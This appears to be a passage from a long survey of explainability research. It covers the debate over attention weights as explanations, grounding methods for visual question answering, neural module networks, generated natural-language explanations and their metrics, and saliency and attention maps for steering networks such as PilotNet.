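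They compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, again using rank correlation. On film reviews, attention's average correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They attributed the difference to how recurrent networks work: the numbers stored at one word may contain information from all the others, so the attention weight on "was" may reflect other words. Image regions have a similar problem in the upper layers of a convolutional network.

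In the other test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one negative review, the network had put most of its attention on "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that prediction by a median of only 0.006. Shuffling did change the output considerably in some cases where a few words were decisive, such as patient records that mentioned diabetes.

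Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. The parts of a network that compute attention are trained together with the rest, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, may be ones that no trained network would produce. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only possible one.

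They ran four tests. The simplest gave every word the same attention weight, which barely reduced accuracy on two sets of news texts. They dropped those datasets because attention can't explain much in a network that is nearly as accurate without it. They also retrained the same network from different random starting points, and on the diabetes records its attention varied a good deal even without an adversary. They then trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words, which was harder than altering the weights separately for each text but still worked. On film reviews, one such network was as accurate as the original, although its attention differed from the original's by more than half the maximum possible amount.

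The remaining test used attention weights as a guide for a much simpler network that processes each word separately. The table shows F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and have a maximum of 1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
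| Network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful, so they aren't arbitrary. This shows that they pick out informative words, but it doesn't quite show how the original network used them. The imitating networks are also weaker evidence against attention than they look, because each is a different network whose unusual attention may correctly describe its own computation.

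Jain and Wallace's test shuffles the attention weights of the network being explained, and its result largely holds. If shuffling leaves the output unchanged, the particular pattern of weights did not determine it. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their own findings should make people cautious about looking for the one faithful explanation in attention weights, though attention may still provide a plausible one. Neither paper tested images. According to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the debate is unlikely to end soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) found attention maps unsuitable for increasing people's trust and reliance, even on tasks where the maps agree with other importance measures.

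### Training models to use the right regions

Researchers also used human attention maps to correct networks. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced HINT, which ranks image regions by the gradient of the correct answer's score and penalises the network during training when this ranking differs from the human one. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) penalised a network when an important region influenced a wrong answer more than the right one. Both methods improved accuracy on VQA-CP, apparently because the networks had learned to use the right evidence.

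Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested that interpretation in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*. They trained networks with the same methods but replaced the human regions with irrelevant or random ones, and the gains were similar. A simple penalty that used no human maps also came close to the best published results. They concluded that scores rose because the extra penalty kept networks from fitting the language priors too closely, not because the networks used the image better. This helps on VQA-CP because its test set is designed to make the common training answers wrong.

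### Questions as programs

Attention maps are meant to show how a network found an answer, even though nobody designed its computation to be read. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built the steps into the model. They observed that questions share parts. For example, "where is the dog?" has something in common with both "what color is the dog?" and "where is the cat?". A neural module network therefore contains a set of small networks, called modules, each intended for one job, such as finding dogs or naming colours. A parser analyses the question's grammar and determines which modules to connect.

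The usual test for such models was CLEVR, by Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), who wanted a dataset with minimal biases that would show which kinds of reasoning a model fails at. A computer generates its pictures of simple objects, and each question comes with a program that gives the correct steps, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes. For "How many things are left of the red cube?", the program is

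filter(red) → filter(cube) → relate(left) → count

Suppose the picture shows, from left to right, a green ball, a blue cylinder, a red cube and a red ball. Each module except the last passes on an attention map, which might have these values:

| Module | Green ball | Blue cylinder | Red cube | Red ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filter(red) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| filter(cube) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
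| relate(left) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The count module turns the last map into the answer "2". If the model answered "1" instead, an engineer could check the maps in order and find, for example, that relate(left) had missed the green ball. In the stacked attention network, no step has a specific task, so an engineer has no expected result to compare its maps with. The modules still need checking because training that rewards only the final answer doesn't ensure that each module does the task it is named for.

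The parser was a weak point because a wrong analysis of the question produced the wrong network. *Learning to Reason* (2017) replaced the parser with a network that predicts the arrangement of modules and was first trained to imitate example programs. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) removed the need for these examples by running several modules at each step and blending their outputs, which made the program less definite but easier to learn.

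*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018) dropped named modules. Its model, MAC, repeats one general-purpose cell that keeps the current instruction separate from the results so far. A reader gets a series of attention maps but no program, so the doubts about attention apply to each step. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018), by contrast, one network converts the picture into a list of objects with their properties, another converts the question into a program, and ordinary code runs the program on the list. The program therefore shows the actual reasoning steps, and only the two conversions remain opaque.

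Models with readable steps lost little or no accuracy on CLEVR. The module networks in *Learning to Reason* made nearly 50% fewer errors than the best attention models of the time. According to *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language* (2023), MAC later reached 98.9% accuracy, leaving almost no room for less readable models to do better. But CLEVR suits this approach unusually well. It has a small set of shapes, colours, sizes and materials, and its questions come from templates, so a short list of modules covers them all.

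Photographs and freely worded questions were harder for module networks. Andreas and colleagues reported the best results on the VQA photographs in 2015, but in the VQA-CP comparison two years later, the module network scored 51.62% on VQA v2, almost the same as the simple network without attention and 8 points below MCB. Readability does not account for all of that gap, since MCB also used a stronger network to extract image features. On VQA-CP v2 the module network beat the stacked attention network, but its accuracy still fell by nearly half. Agrawal and colleagues suspected that the cause was a second path through the model, which fed the whole question to the answer stage alongside the program. This path would let a language prior influence the answer while the displayed program played little part.

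Their own model, GVQA, was designed to block that path. When the question is "What color is the dog?", one part of the model determines that the answer must be a colour. Another part, which doesn't receive the words "What color is the", finds the dog and lists properties such as "black" and "furry". The model then picks the property that is a colour. Restricting the model in this way made it both easier to interpret and more robust. GVQA did significantly better than the stacked attention network on both versions of VQA-CP and sometimes beat MCB.

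### Tests on current models

Researchers still test large vision-language models by removing the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that several open models answered 40 to 69% of its basic questions correctly with the image and only 5 to 9% without it, so their answers to these questions clearly depended on the image. The models did much worse on new questions written from the image, with Phi-4 Multimodal falling from 49.8% to 10.0%, although these questions may simply be harder, according to the paper.

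In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) correctly without the image, which seems to show the opposite. But nearly half of the questions were multiple choice, and if five models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time. The 46% figure is useful for finding questions that don't require the image, but it is weak evidence of how often any one model guesses.

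Removing only part of the image gives results that are harder to interpret. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), two models had to say whether a given object was in a picture. Deleting a random 75% of the units the models divide an image into reduced accuracy by only about 3%. The models may have answered from priors, or the remaining quarter may have been enough to recognise most objects.

*To See or To Please* (2026) replaced the pictures with blank ones and sorted 9,000 responses from nine models. It classed 18.6% as language shortcuts, in which the words alone were enough to produce the answer. In another 28.1%, the model detected that the picture was blank, as measured with statements such as "The image is completely black", but answered anyway. The models had similar accuracy on the real pictures, between 66.9% and 75.8%, but their reliance on the pictures varied widely. Pixtral-12B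 detected the blank picture and still answered in 71.8% of cases.

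## 2016 to 2020: explanations written as sentences

An attention map can show which parts of an input a network used, but not what it detected there. From 2016, researchers also trained networks to generate explanations in ordinary sentences, which people could read without knowing about neural networks.

### Captions, definitions and explanations

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. Each photograph came with five sentences that people had written to describe the bird, not to explain why it belonged to its species.

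"Generating Visual Explanations" (2016) distinguished an explanation from a caption and a class definition. For a photograph of a western grebe, the caption "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" is true but would also fit a Laysan albatross. A class definition is the same for every picture of a species, so it may mention features that a particular picture lacks. The paper's definition of the downy woodpecker included a red spot on the head, which only some of the photographs showed. An explanation should be true of the picture and single out the species, for example by mentioning the grebe's red eye.

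In their system, a classifier first predicts the species. A recurrent network then writes a sentence one word at a time, using the image features and the predicted species. Its first training signal, the relevance loss, compares its word predictions with a human description:

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀ … wₜ, I, C)

where wₜ is word t of the description, I the image and C the species. The loss is small if the network gives each correct next word a high probability. But it does nothing to favour wording that separates one species from another.

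The second signal is a reward for class-specific wording:

R = p(C | sentence)

The reward R is the probability that a separate text classifier, given only the generated sentence, assigns to the correct species. If "this is a black bird" gives the bronzed cowbird a probability of 0.03 and "this is a black bird with a red eye" gives it 0.3, the second sentence receives ten times the reward. Training cannot compute a gradient through the choice of a word, because the choice is discrete. It therefore uses a reinforcement learning technique in which the network samples a sentence and training raises that sentence's probability in proportion to its reward. The full training objective is to minimise L − λE[R], where E[R] is the average reward and λ is its weight.

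Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five models for 91 photographs. The table also gives CIDEr, a text-overlap score that counts the word sequences a sentence shares with human ones and gives more weight to rare sequences:

| Model | Uses image | Uses species | Trained with reward | CIDEr | Average rank (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | no | yes | no | 43.8 | 2.92 |
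| Caption | yes | no | no | 42.0 | 3.11 |
| Explanation without reward | yes | yes | no | 44.7 | 2.97 |
| Explanation without species | yes | no | yes | 51.9 | 3.22 |
| Full explanation model | yes | yes | yes | 56.7 | 2.78 |

The full model had the best CIDEr score and the best average rank from the bird watchers, but its rank was only slightly better than the 3 that five equally good models would each average. The bird watchers ranked the definition model second, although it receives no image. The model with the second-best CIDEr score had the worst rank, an early sign that text overlap was a poor guide to the quality of explanations.

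Hendricks and colleagues also gave the sentence generator pictures of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole wrongly labelled as painted buntings. Painted buntings are brightly coloured, and the generated sentences mentioned colours that were not in the pictures. Some of the details presented as evidence therefore came from what the generator had learned about the species.

### Checking the sentence against the picture

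Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, tried to remove such errors with a phrase-critic, a network that scores how well a sentence fits the image. The system works in five steps:

1. The 2016 model generates 100 candidate sentences.
2. A program extracts phrases such as "red beak" and "black face" from each one.
3. A localisation network finds the region that best matches each phrase and scores the match.
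4. The phrase-critic combines the phrases, regions and match scores into one relevance score for the sentence.
5. The system discards sentences that the generator considers improbable, which are often clumsy, and outputs the most relevant of the rest.

Averaging the match scores would not be enough, because they are not comparable. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye", since a belly has no clear outline. The critic learns from pairs of sentences, one true and one with altered phrases, such as "black head" in place of "red head". Its loss is

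max(0, S(false) − S(true) + 1)

where S is the relevance score. The loss reaches zero once the true sentence leads by at least 1.

Online workers then checked the phrases against 2,000 photographs. They found no errors in 60 to 62% of the critic's sentences, compared with 51 to 52% of the 2016 model's (the paper's table and text give slightly different figures). In one sentence with a mistake, the critic accepted "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit.

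The critic compares the sentence with the photograph without using the classifier. If a classifier recognised cardinals by the branches they sit on, the critic would still accept a sentence about a red beak.

### Pointing and writing

For *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Park, Hendricks and colleagues asked people to write explanations. Their first dataset, VQA-X, has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs. They avoided questions such as "What is the color of the banana?", whose answers are hard to explain, and chose ones that people had judged a child would need to be at least nine to answer. They also used the paired images from VQA v2. According to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an early report on the project, annotators saw the image, question and answer and wrote what would follow the word "because".

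The second dataset, ACT-X, has 54,090 explanations for 18,030 pictures of 397 activities. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because" in at least ten words and without naming the activity. For a sample of pictures in both datasets, other annotators outlined the regions that best justified the answer.

Park and colleagues' model has two parts. The answering part uses an attention map to choose an answer. The explanation part takes the image, question and chosen answer, computes a new attention map, and writes a sentence from the features this map selects. The new map is the model's "pointing", and it is trained only indirectly, through the sentences it helps produce.

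For cases the model had answered correctly, judges rated 45.1% of its VQA-X sentences and 38.2% of its ACT-X sentences as equal to or better than the human explanation. These figures fell to 34.5% and 22.9% when Park and colleagues trained the model on ordinary image descriptions instead of explanations, so collecting explanations was worthwhile.

To measure pointing, they computed the rank correlation between each attention map and the regions people had marked:

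| | VQA-X | ACT-X | Das and colleagues' maps from blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from the answering part | 0.221 | 0.010 | 0.223 |
| Map from the explanation part | 0.342 | 0.393 | 0.396 |

Park and colleagues concluded that learning to write explanations improves pointing. The improvement is large, but some of it may come from the explanation part receiving the answer, which the answering part has to work out. More importantly, the explanation part computes its map after the model has chosen the answer, so the map that agrees better with people is not the one the model used to choose.

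In another test, people guessed whether the model had answered correctly. They saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. Explanations raised their accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0% on VQA-X and from 51.5% to 80.5% on ACT-X. However, an explanation can reveal the hidden answer. For one picture, the model wrongly chose "vacuuming" and wrote a sentence to justify it. Anyone who knew the correct activity could tell from such a sentence that the model was wrong, without learning what caused the error.

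### Explanations made from captions

Collecting explanations from people was expensive, so Li, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *VQA-E*, generated them from existing captions. Their program found the caption closest in meaning to a question and its answer, turned the question and answer into a statement, and merged the two sentences. After they discarded poor matches, 269,786 explanations remained, covering 41% of the question-answer pairs in VQA v2. The explanations covered 90% of questions that began "What sport is" but only 4% of those that began "Do you", because captions rarely contain evidence for matters of opinion.

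People rated the relevance of VQA-E's explanations at 4.23 out of 5, compared with 2.72 for the unmodified captions. In a later human evaluation, reported in *e-ViL* (2021), evaluators found that only 66.5% of the explanations supported the answer. *e-ViL* left VQA-E out of its comparison for this reason.

Training a model to explain its answers raised its accuracy on VQA v2 from 61.78% to 63.51%. Replacing the explanations with unmodified relevant captions gave 62.18%, and replacing them with random captions of the same image gave 58.74%. Li and colleagues suggest that writing a good explanation requires a model to use the image, which would counteract language priors.

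### Choosing a reason

*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a task that uses multiple-choice questions to avoid the problem of grading free text. It has 290,000 questions about 110,000 film scenes, such as why one person is pointing at another. A model chooses one of four answers and then one of four reasons, and gets credit only if both are right.

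Wrong options written by people often have a recognisable style, so the wrong options in VCR are correct answers to other questions. Each answer appears once as the right option and three times as a wrong one, so a model that sees only the options gains little. An algorithm selected wrong options that were relevant to the question but differed in meaning from the right answer. These are the test results:

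| | Answer | Reason, given the correct answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.2% |
| Best existing VQA model | 46.2% | 36.8% | 17.2% |
| BERT, a language model without the image | 53.9% | 64.5% | 35.0% |
| R2C, the paper's own model | 65.1% | 67.3% | 44.0% |
| People | 91.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |

BERT chose reasons almost as well as R2C without access to the image, so the wording of the question and answer was often enough to identify the reason. Accuracy in choosing the right answer on the validation questions later rose from 63.8% with R2C to 69.8% with the best model in *e-ViL*. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) still described VCR as far from solved, though it predates today's vision-language models.

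Choosing the correct reason doesn't show how a model reached its answer. In the second step, every model receives the correct answer, even if it chose a different one in the first. *From Recognition to Cognition* also trained a separate network for each step, so the network that picked the reason was not the one that picked the answer.

### Introspection and rationalisation

In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged that their sentences explained how the visible evidence fits the classifier's output, and did not describe the classifier's computation. An introspective explanation does describe the computation, as in their example "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". They chose to explain the visible evidence because people who don't know how the network works can use such explanations. In 2018 they called these explanations rationalisations.

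The main objection to this approach is that the training sentences contain no information about how any model works, because annotators saw an image and a correct answer but no model. A generator trained on these sentences learns how people justify answers. If one VQA model answers "no" in the street scene because it detects the bus, and another because of a language prior, a generator that receives only the image, question and answer will write "because a bus is pulling out" for both. Park and colleagues' generator also receives features from the answering part of the model, which could carry some information about how that part produced the answer, but training does not require the sentence to reflect this.

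Most researchers scored generated explanations by their overlap with human ones. The most common score, BLEU, counts shared sequences of words. It doesn't use the model at all, so both street-scene models would get the same score. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that BLEU can even give the wrong explanation a higher score. If a model incorrectly answers "yes", the sentence "because the road is clear" supports its answer but shares few words with the human explanation, "because a bus is pulling out". Repeating the human explanation would get a perfect score, although it supports "no".

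### When the explanation gives away the answer

Hase and colleagues proposed testing explanations by whether they help an observer, called the simulator, predict the model's output. A simple accuracy score would be misleading, since an explanation like "because it is not safe to cross" lets the simulator predict "no" without learning anything about the reason. They call this leakage, and count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone.

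Their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), first computes a gain for each case:

gain = (1 if correct with input and explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if correct with input alone, otherwise 0)

It then averages the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases, and takes the mean of the two averages:

LAS = ½ × (average gain, leaking + average gain, non-leaking)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations give away the answer and 20 do not:

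| | Leaking (80 cases) | Non-leaking (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with input alone | 40 | 10 |
| Correct with input and explanation | 80 | 6 |
| Average gain | +0.50 | −0.20 |

The explanations raise the simulator's overall accuracy from 50% to 86%, but LAS is only 0.15 because the explanations that didn't give away the answer lowered its accuracy. LAS only partly corrects for leakage. It limits the leaking group to half of the score, but an explanation that only restates the answer still counts as a gain whenever the simulator could not have predicted the answer from the input alone.

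Hase and colleagues tested explanations on two text tasks, using the language model T5 as the simulator. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, two models had almost the same BLEU scores, 19.5 and 19.4, but their LAS scores were −15.8 and 4.3 percentage points. Only the model with the higher LAS received its own answer before writing the explanation. Human explanations had an LAS of 4.3 on this task and 14.7 on commonsense questions, where the best model reached 10.3. Having to write explanations did not significantly change the models' accuracy on the tasks.

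The same study found that the best predictor of how highly online workers rated an explanation was whether it leaked the answer. T5 was an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers acted as simulators on 600 cases, their gains had a correlation of only 0.29 with T5's.

LAS improves on BLEU because it depends on what the model answered. However, it measures whether a sentence helps to predict that answer, and Jacovi and Goldberg showed, with an example of highlighted punctuation marks, that an explanation can do this without reflecting the model's reasoning.

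### Comparing models and scores

*e-ViL* compared four models on VQA-X, VCR and a new dataset, e-SNLI-VE, in which a model determines whether a sentence is true of a picture, false or undecidable. Human judges first answered each question themselves. They then rated whether the explanation justified the answer, on a scale from "no" (0) to "yes" (100). Only cases that the model had answered correctly counted:

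| Source of explanations | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' model | 65.4 | 59.6 | 52.7 |
| FME | 63.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| RVT | 67.1 | 59.4 | 61.8 |
| e-UG, the paper's own model | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 |
| The dataset's own explanations | 84.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 |

RVT generates its explanations with GPT-2, a language model, and uses little information from the image. It still did better on average than Park and colleagues' model and FME, which suggests that fluent writing can make up for limited visual information. VQA-X was the easiest dataset, partly because many of its explanations follow from the answer. For example, someone told that a woman is "surfing" could guess "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" without seeing the picture.

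*e-ViL* also compared ten automatic scores with the human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. BERTScore, which compares meanings as well as exact words, had the highest correlation over all datasets, at 0.293. The highest correlation on VQA-X was 0.438, but none exceeded 0.138 on VCR, where BLEU had no significant relation to the ratings. A question in VCR can have many good explanations that share few words. *e-ViL* left the faithfulness of explanations to future work, so its ratings, like the overlap scores, measure plausibility.

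### Written reasoning in current models

Current vision-language models often write their reasoning before they answer, so the text can influence the answer, which it could not do in Park and colleagues' model. The text may still not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found that models can reach correct answers through steps that don't match the image, and wrong answers through steps that do, but it did not test whether the steps match the model's computation. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) comes closer to testing introspection, and concludes that people follow the rules they give for their own judgements, while vision-language models do not. It also criticises earlier benchmarks for using only questions with a correct answer, which makes it impossible to separate unfaithful reasoning from the difficulty of the question. *Counterfactual Tests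 for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has models explain their answer first, naming only the objects relevant to the decision, and then measures the probability of each answer with that explanation in the input.

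## 2016 to 2019: heat maps for steering networks

Engineers have a stronger reason to check what a steering network responds to than what a VQA model responds to, because a steering error can cause a crash. The question became practical in 2016, when engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA returned to the approach of ALVINN, the 1988 steering network, with a convolutional network and far more data. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes their system, DAVE-2, which NVIDIA later renamed PilotNet.

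### PilotNet

PilotNet receives one image from a camera behind the windscreen and outputs 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the curve the car should follow. A right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, and the same bend to the left gives −0.02. On a straight road the output is 0, whereas r would be infinite. The network has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It has about 250,000 parameters, roughly seven times as many as ALVINN, and processes 30 images per second.

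By March 2016 Bojarski and colleagues had recorded about 72 hours of human driving, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. They trained the network only on stretches where the driver stayed in one lane. Good drivers rarely drift towards the edge, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover. Two extra cameras, to the left and right, supplied off-centre views, and software simulated further shifts and rotations. The engineers paired each of these images with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

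In simulation they counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the centre of its lane, and assumed that each would take a human driver six seconds:

autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / seconds driven) × 100%

If each intervention counts as six seconds, ten interventions in ten minutes give 90% autonomy. "End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" reports that on real roads the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. At six seconds each, that would be about one intervention every five minutes.

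Bojarski and colleagues argued against human-readable intermediate steps such as lane detection, because engineers choose them for ease of interpretation, which does not guarantee the best driving. But they also listed better visualisation of the network's internal processing as future work. They displayed feature maps from the first two layers, which traced the outline of an unpaved road but contained mostly noise for a picture of a forest. The maps show that early layers respond to road edges, but not whether the steering depends on those edges.

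### Why a steering angle is hard to explain

Most heat maps for classifiers start from the score of a named class, and a positive value means evidence for that class. A steering command is a single number whose sign gives the direction. Suppose the left lane line raises PilotNet's output by 0.02, which steers the car right, and the right lane line lowers it by 0.02. The output is 0, and the car drives straight because of both lines, but a method that discards negative values, as Grad-CAM does, would highlight only the left one.

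A classifier also comes with a list of alternatives, so one can ask why it chose "bus" and not "lorry". A steering network outputs a number, and people have little reason to ask why it chose 0.010 and not 0.011. They ask why the car swerved or missed the bend, but the network has no output for "swerve", so somebody has to decide how large a change in steering counts as one.

Two good drivers may enter the same bend at slightly different points, so one image has no single correct steering angle. Each steering command also changes the next camera image. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a small steering error puts the car in a position where the next decision may be harder.

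### VisualBackProp

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, developed a heat map as a debugging tool for steering networks. They reasoned that feature maps contain less and less irrelevant information as one moves deeper into a network, but also lose resolution. Their method uses the deep maps to decide which details to keep from the shallow ones:

1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
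2. Scale the deepest averaged map up to the size of the map in the layer before it.
3. Multiply the two maps position by position.
4. Scale the result up again, multiply it by the next averaged map, and repeat until it reaches the size of the input image.
5. Rescale the values to between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a deep map has only two positions, [4, 0], and an earlier map has four, [1, 3, 2, 5]. Scaling up the deep map gives [4, 4, 0, 0], and multiplying it by the earlier map gives [4, 12, 0, 0], or [0.33, 1, 0, 0] after rescaling. The strongest response in the earlier layer, the 5, disappears because the deeper layer did not respond at that position.

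Speed mattered because the engineers wanted to watch the map while the car was driving. At 30 images per second, the car's computer has about 33 milliseconds to process each image and steer. On the same graphics card, VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds per map and layer-wise relevance propagation took 24.6. Bojarski and colleagues judged the two methods' maps very similar, but only by eye, because they knew of no standard way to measure map quality.

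The maps looked sensible. When the left lane marking disappeared between one frame and the next, the highlight moved to the right marking. The maps did not highlight horizontal lines across the road. *Deep Steering* (2017) applied the method to a different steering network and found strong responses to lane markings and nearby cars.

However, none of the five steps uses the steering command. The calculation stops at the last convolutional layer and ignores the fully connected layers, which PilotNet's designers intended as the controller. If someone changed the weights in those layers so that the car steered left instead of right, the map would stay the same. Bojarski and colleagues' mathematical justification has the same limit, because it concerns a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer. They proved that VisualBackProp gives pixel X the value

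c × X × Σ (over all paths) Π (activities along the path)

where c is a constant and each path leads from the pixel through active units to the last convolutional layer. The contribution they wanted to measure also depends on the weights along each path. They argued that the difference is small for small filters and left a closer study to future work. Since the activities are never negative, the map cannot distinguish a region that pushes the car left from one that pushes it right.

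*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) modified the method to include the fully connected layers. It also reported that large values in the original method could produce something like a blurred copy of the whole image, so it rescaled each layer's features to correct this.

### Shifting the road

VisualBackProp ignores the network's output, so only an experiment could show whether the regions it highlights controlled the steering. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) reported one on PilotNet in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*. They selected all pixels above a threshold in the heat map and expanded these regions by 30 pixels, to allow for the large patch of the image that feeds each deep unit. They then made three kinds of altered image by moving only the selected regions sideways, only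 the background, or the whole picture.

Researchers measured the median change in PilotNet's steering across 200 images. Moving the selected regions changed the steering in proportion to the distance moved, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving the background had a much smaller effect.

This test suits a steering network better than covering parts of the image because it has an expected result. If the road moves left, the car should steer further left. The test also partly answers the objection that altered images are unfamiliar to the network. Moving the background breaks the image along the same edges as moving the selected regions, but it changed the steering far less, so the breaks alone can't explain the result.

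The test is less informative about how precise the maps are. Bojarski and colleagues chose the 30 pixels by trial and error and gave no figure for how much of the picture the expanded regions covered. They also tested no other kind of map for comparison, so a program that marked strong edges near the road might have passed too. The result is a median over 200 images, so the maps could still be wrong for individual images.

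### Attention with a causal filter

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built an attention map into the steering network and then tested it region by region. Convolutional layers reduce each video frame to a 10-by-20 grid, and a recurrent network, which carries information from frame to frame, gives each grid position an attention weight. The network keeps the weighted features separate instead of adding them together as the stacked attention network for VQA does, which preserves each feature's position for later layers. Kim and Canny found that keeping the features separate made the steering considerably more accurate.

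They treated the attention map as a list of candidates. Attention has to let through anything that might matter, such as bushes in places where road signs often stand, and later layers then settle whether it does. The filter works as follows:

1. Scale the attention map up to the size of the image.
2. Scatter 500 points over it, more densely where attention is higher.
3. Group points that lie close together into clusters and discard isolated ones.
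4. Draw an outline around each cluster and set all the pixels inside it to zero.
5. Run the network again. If the masked region made a difference, keep it in the map, and otherwise remove it.

Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of video from three sources. The errors below are average differences, in degrees, between the network's steering angle and the human driver's on test video. The range for attention covers three settings of how widely it spreads:

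| | Comma.ai | Hyundai research centre | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 7 hours, highway and urban | 1 hour, highway | 8 hours, urban |
| Error, no attention, fully connected | 2.54 | 1.27 | 4.12 |
| Error, no attention, recurrent | 2.58 | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| Error, with attention | 2.44–2.56 | 1.18–1.25 | 4.15–4.19 |
| Attended regions with no effect | 62% | 58% | not given |

Attention barely changed accuracy. On the Udacity video the error rose by less than a tenth of a degree over the fully connected network, and on the other two the error mostly fell slightly. More importantly, the last row shows that more than half of the regions a viewer would have taken for reasons had no effect on the steering when masked. This was direct evidence against reading attention maps as explanations, two years before the dispute about attention in text models.

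The filter can remove too much, though. Like occlusion, it can miss evidence that occurs twice. If the network can steer by either the left or the right lane marking, as the moving highlight in VisualBackProp suggests, the filter may discard both. Kim and Canny also describe the criterion in two ways, as an effect on the network's output and as a loss of accuracy. These criteria give different results when a region misleads the network. Masking that region improves the steering, so a filter based on lost accuracy would discard the region that caused the error.

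### More information, worse driving

Kim and Canny measured error on recorded video, where a human driver controlled the car and the network only predicted the steering. A network can do well on this test and still drive badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why with an invented example in which two networks learn to brake by imitating a driver. The first network's input shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second network's input is the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both have low training error. On the road, the second network brakes for pedestrians, while the first brakes only if the light is already on.

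For example, suppose the driver brakes for three seconds, the camera records ten frames per second, and the light appears in the picture one frame late. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then right for 29 of the 30 braking frames. It is wrong on the first one and again just after the driver releases the pedal. On a recording these are two small errors, but a network that controls the car by this rule never starts to brake, because the light stays off until something else applies the brakes.

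More generally, the driver responds to only some features of the scene, but the driver's last action leaves traces in the next observation. These traces predict the next action well, since people who are braking usually keep braking. The correlation holds while the human drives but breaks down when the network takes over.

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect on purpose in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without a record of the previous action, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new demonstrations. When the networks had to perform the tasks themselves, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed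 completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

For driving, they relied on an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the realistic street scenes of the video game GTA V. One network received the car's past positions and the other did not:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
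| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the network that predicted less well drove better on every measure. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The results fit that explanation, although Wang and colleagues did not test what their network had learned from the history.

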